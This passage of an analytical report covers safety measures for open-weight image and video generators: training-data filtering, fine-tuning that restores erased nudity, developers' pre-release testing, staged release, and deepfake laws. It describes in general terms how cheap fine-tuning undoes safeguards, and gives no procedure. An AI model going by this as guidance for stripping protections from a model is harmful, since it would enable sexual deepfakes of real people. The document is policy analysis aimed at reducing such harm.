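A language-model study had much more favourable results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models whose protections were added after training. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt.

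The difference probably comes from what each model had to learn. Specialised biology consists of many separate facts, and knowing some of them doesn't reveal the rest. A child wearing glasses is a new combination of familiar things. Nudity is probably closer to the glasses example, since a model could piece it together from related pictures. The long resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is therefore weak evidence that filtered image generators would resist relearning nudity. A comparable result for violence is even less likely, because there is no obvious set of images to filter out.

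### Stable Diffusion 2 and its users

In November 2022, Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, tried filtering its training images. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, an automatic detector scored how likely each image was to be unsafe. For version 2.0, the developers set the threshold at 0.1, which excludes many images that are probably harmless. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said the aim was to prevent child abuse images. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he argued that an open model could include children or explicit content, but not both.

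Some users accused the company of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque replied that users could fine-tune explicit content back in. He also said that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it.

The filter had also excluded many ordinary pictures of people, so the model drew people less well. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced that the company had loosened the filter in response to users. It trained version 2.1 further with the threshold at 0.98, which excludes only images the detector rates as almost certainly unsafe.

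Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, later counted the versions of each model on Civitai, a site where people share fine-tuned models. The last column gives the number of versions tagged as explicit for every version without that tag.

| Original model | Explicit images in the training data | Versions tagged as explicit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 |
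| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering and reduced explicit use, but note that other changes to the models may have contributed. Their ratios imply about 75,700 non-explicit versions of Stable Diffusion 1.x and 930 of Stable Diffusion 2.x, the filtered model. The filtered model had about 200 times fewer explicit versions and about 80 times fewer non-explicit ones, so most of the drop in explicit versions came from people making fewer versions of any kind.

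Users had reasons besides the filter to avoid Stable Diffusion 2. Version 2 used a new text encoder, and Fortune (2022) reported that it made celebrities and particular artists' styles harder to reproduce. Anyone who wanted explicit images could also keep using version 1, which was already on people's computers. Most users therefore had no need to restore explicit content in version 2, so the low count for that version doesn't show that they were unable to.

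The episode also shows the commercial pressure on a developer that filters its data. Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI resumed training on explicit images with SDXL in July 2023, although SDXL's technical report doesn't describe this part of the data.

### What developers do before release

Black Forest Labs gives one of the more detailed accounts of its precautions in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). The company, which makes the FLUX models, says it filtered nudity and pornography from its training data, then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress sexual deepfakes and child abuse images. An outside firm, Cinder, tested the FLUX.2 models with nearly 4,000 prompts, and people judged the results. The suppression reduced successful attacks by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the models. The company also reports that its models had less than a tenth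 as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models.

Black Forest Labs acknowledges that those tests couldn't directly measure what happens after fine-tuning. It expects its protections to be harder to remove than those of other models. That may be true, but the relearning experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed that a low rate before fine-tuning doesn't predict a low rate afterwards.

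The missing test concerns a main use of open models. In October 2026 Black Forest Labs released a smaller image generator from its next generation. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes the base version as "built for fine-tuning", with software support for LoRA from the first day, and one build runs on consumer graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. This makes the model useful to hobbyists and to companies that can't send their data elsewhere, but it also makes retraining cheap for everyone else.

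Many developers of open-weight video generators publish little about safety. Kamachee and colleagues examined English-language reports on ten popular generators and wrote to the developers. Two developers said they had filtered explicit training data, one in a single sentence and the other only by email. Two said they had tested for explicit output, and five mentioned intimate deepfakes in their licences. None mentioned erasure, protection against retraining, a staged release or tests after fine-tuning. Some may have taken precautions they didn't describe, but outsiders can't evaluate those.

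In a staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later. This gives the developer time to find problems while it can still correct them. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) announced early access to the full model in July 2026, twelve weeks before the smaller open-weight model. Whatever the company's reason for this order, twelve weeks would be long enough to run a fine-tuning test many times. But staging only postpones the loss of control, and any flaw discovered after the weights are public remains in every copy.

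Permanently hosting a model lets a company enforce safeguards, but the company still has to put them in place. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers in 2022, filtered its training data, prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious accounts. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual deepfakes on a large scale. By contrast, people used the image editor of xAI's Grok, also a hosted model, to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour in late December 2025.

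### What a developer can claim by calling a model safe

A good erasure spares people most accidental nudity and stops some misuse by those without the patience or skill to retrain a model. Kamachee and colleagues argue more generally that obstacles reduce harm even when a determined person can overcome them, and even when less careful developers have already released unsafe models.

The main objection is that once one person spends an hour retraining a model and shares the add-on, everyone who downloads it avoids the work. How much protection a longer $t_1$ gives therefore depends on how quickly sharing sites remove such add-ons. Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 LoRA add-ons on the site in 2024. In May 2025 it banned models designed to imitate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face,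 where some stayed available for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

An add-on made for one model usually doesn't work on a model with a different architecture, so people have to make new add-ons for each well-protected new model. This helps only if the new model is good enough to draw people away from the old ones, which Stable Diffusion 2 was not.

Calling an open-weight image generator "safe" without qualification is too strong a claim. A developer can support a narrower claim by reporting how often the released model produces nudity or violence, on which prompts and by whose judgement, along with the same rates after harmless and harmful fine-tuning of a stated length. A school that runs the model unchanged could then see that it is well protected, and a company planning to fine-tune the model would know that it must test again.

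### Who answers for restored content

Someone who deliberately restores nudity and makes a sexual deepfake bears the clearest responsibility. A person who fine-tunes on Pokémon pictures and unexpectedly gets nudes is less clearly responsible, because nothing in the data would have warned them. Developers have had published evidence of this effect since 2024. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that a developer can't currently guarantee that erased content won't return after later updates. A developer who advertises a model as both safe and suitable for fine-tuning should at least tell users this.

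Licences often place responsibility on users. On its *flux.2-klein-4b* page, NVIDIA tells users to add their own filters and monitoring and to make sure their use is legal. On its *FLUX.2-dev* page, Black Forest Labs requires users to share their contact details and accept a non-commercial licence and a use policy before downloading the larger FLUX.2 [dev]. These terms give the company grounds to act against a business that breaks them, but they do little against an anonymous person with a copy on a home computer.

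Kamachee and colleagues argue that responsibility doesn't end with the user. In their view, developers foreseeably contribute to harm if they train on explicit images, add no adequate safeguards and publish the weights, and sharing sites make it worse if they don't remove models designed for abuse. They accept that enough fine-tuning can teach explicit content even to a model trained on filtered data, so a developer who had to stop all such fine-tuning from succeeding could never publish a capable model. Developers could meet a duty to take reasonable precautions, test them under fine-tuning and publish the results. It is fair to hold a fine-tuning service to a stricter standard, because it runs the training itself and can test every model before a customer uses it.

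Laws adopted by the end of 2025 mostly concerned the images and the people who make or share them. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime, under certain conditions, to publish sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent. Platforms for user-uploaded content must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act applies regardless of which model made the image and doesn't require model developers to prevent retraining.

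In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to make one. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator "made or adapted" for producing child sexual abuse images. That wording would cover a general model that someone had fine-tuned for this purpose, but not the original model.

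A 2024 European Union directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training data. Black Forest Labs (2026) published one for FLUX 3. But these summaries don't show whether erased content returns after fine-tuning.

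The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also give a rule of thumb for modified models. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties under the act only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. A run of a few hundred steps uses a tiny fraction of that. A person could therefore undo an erasure completely without taking on those duties, although criminal law would still apply to the resulting images.

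These rules may have changed by December 2026. At the end of 2025, the UK bill was still before Parliament and the Commission had just proposed amendments to the AI Act.
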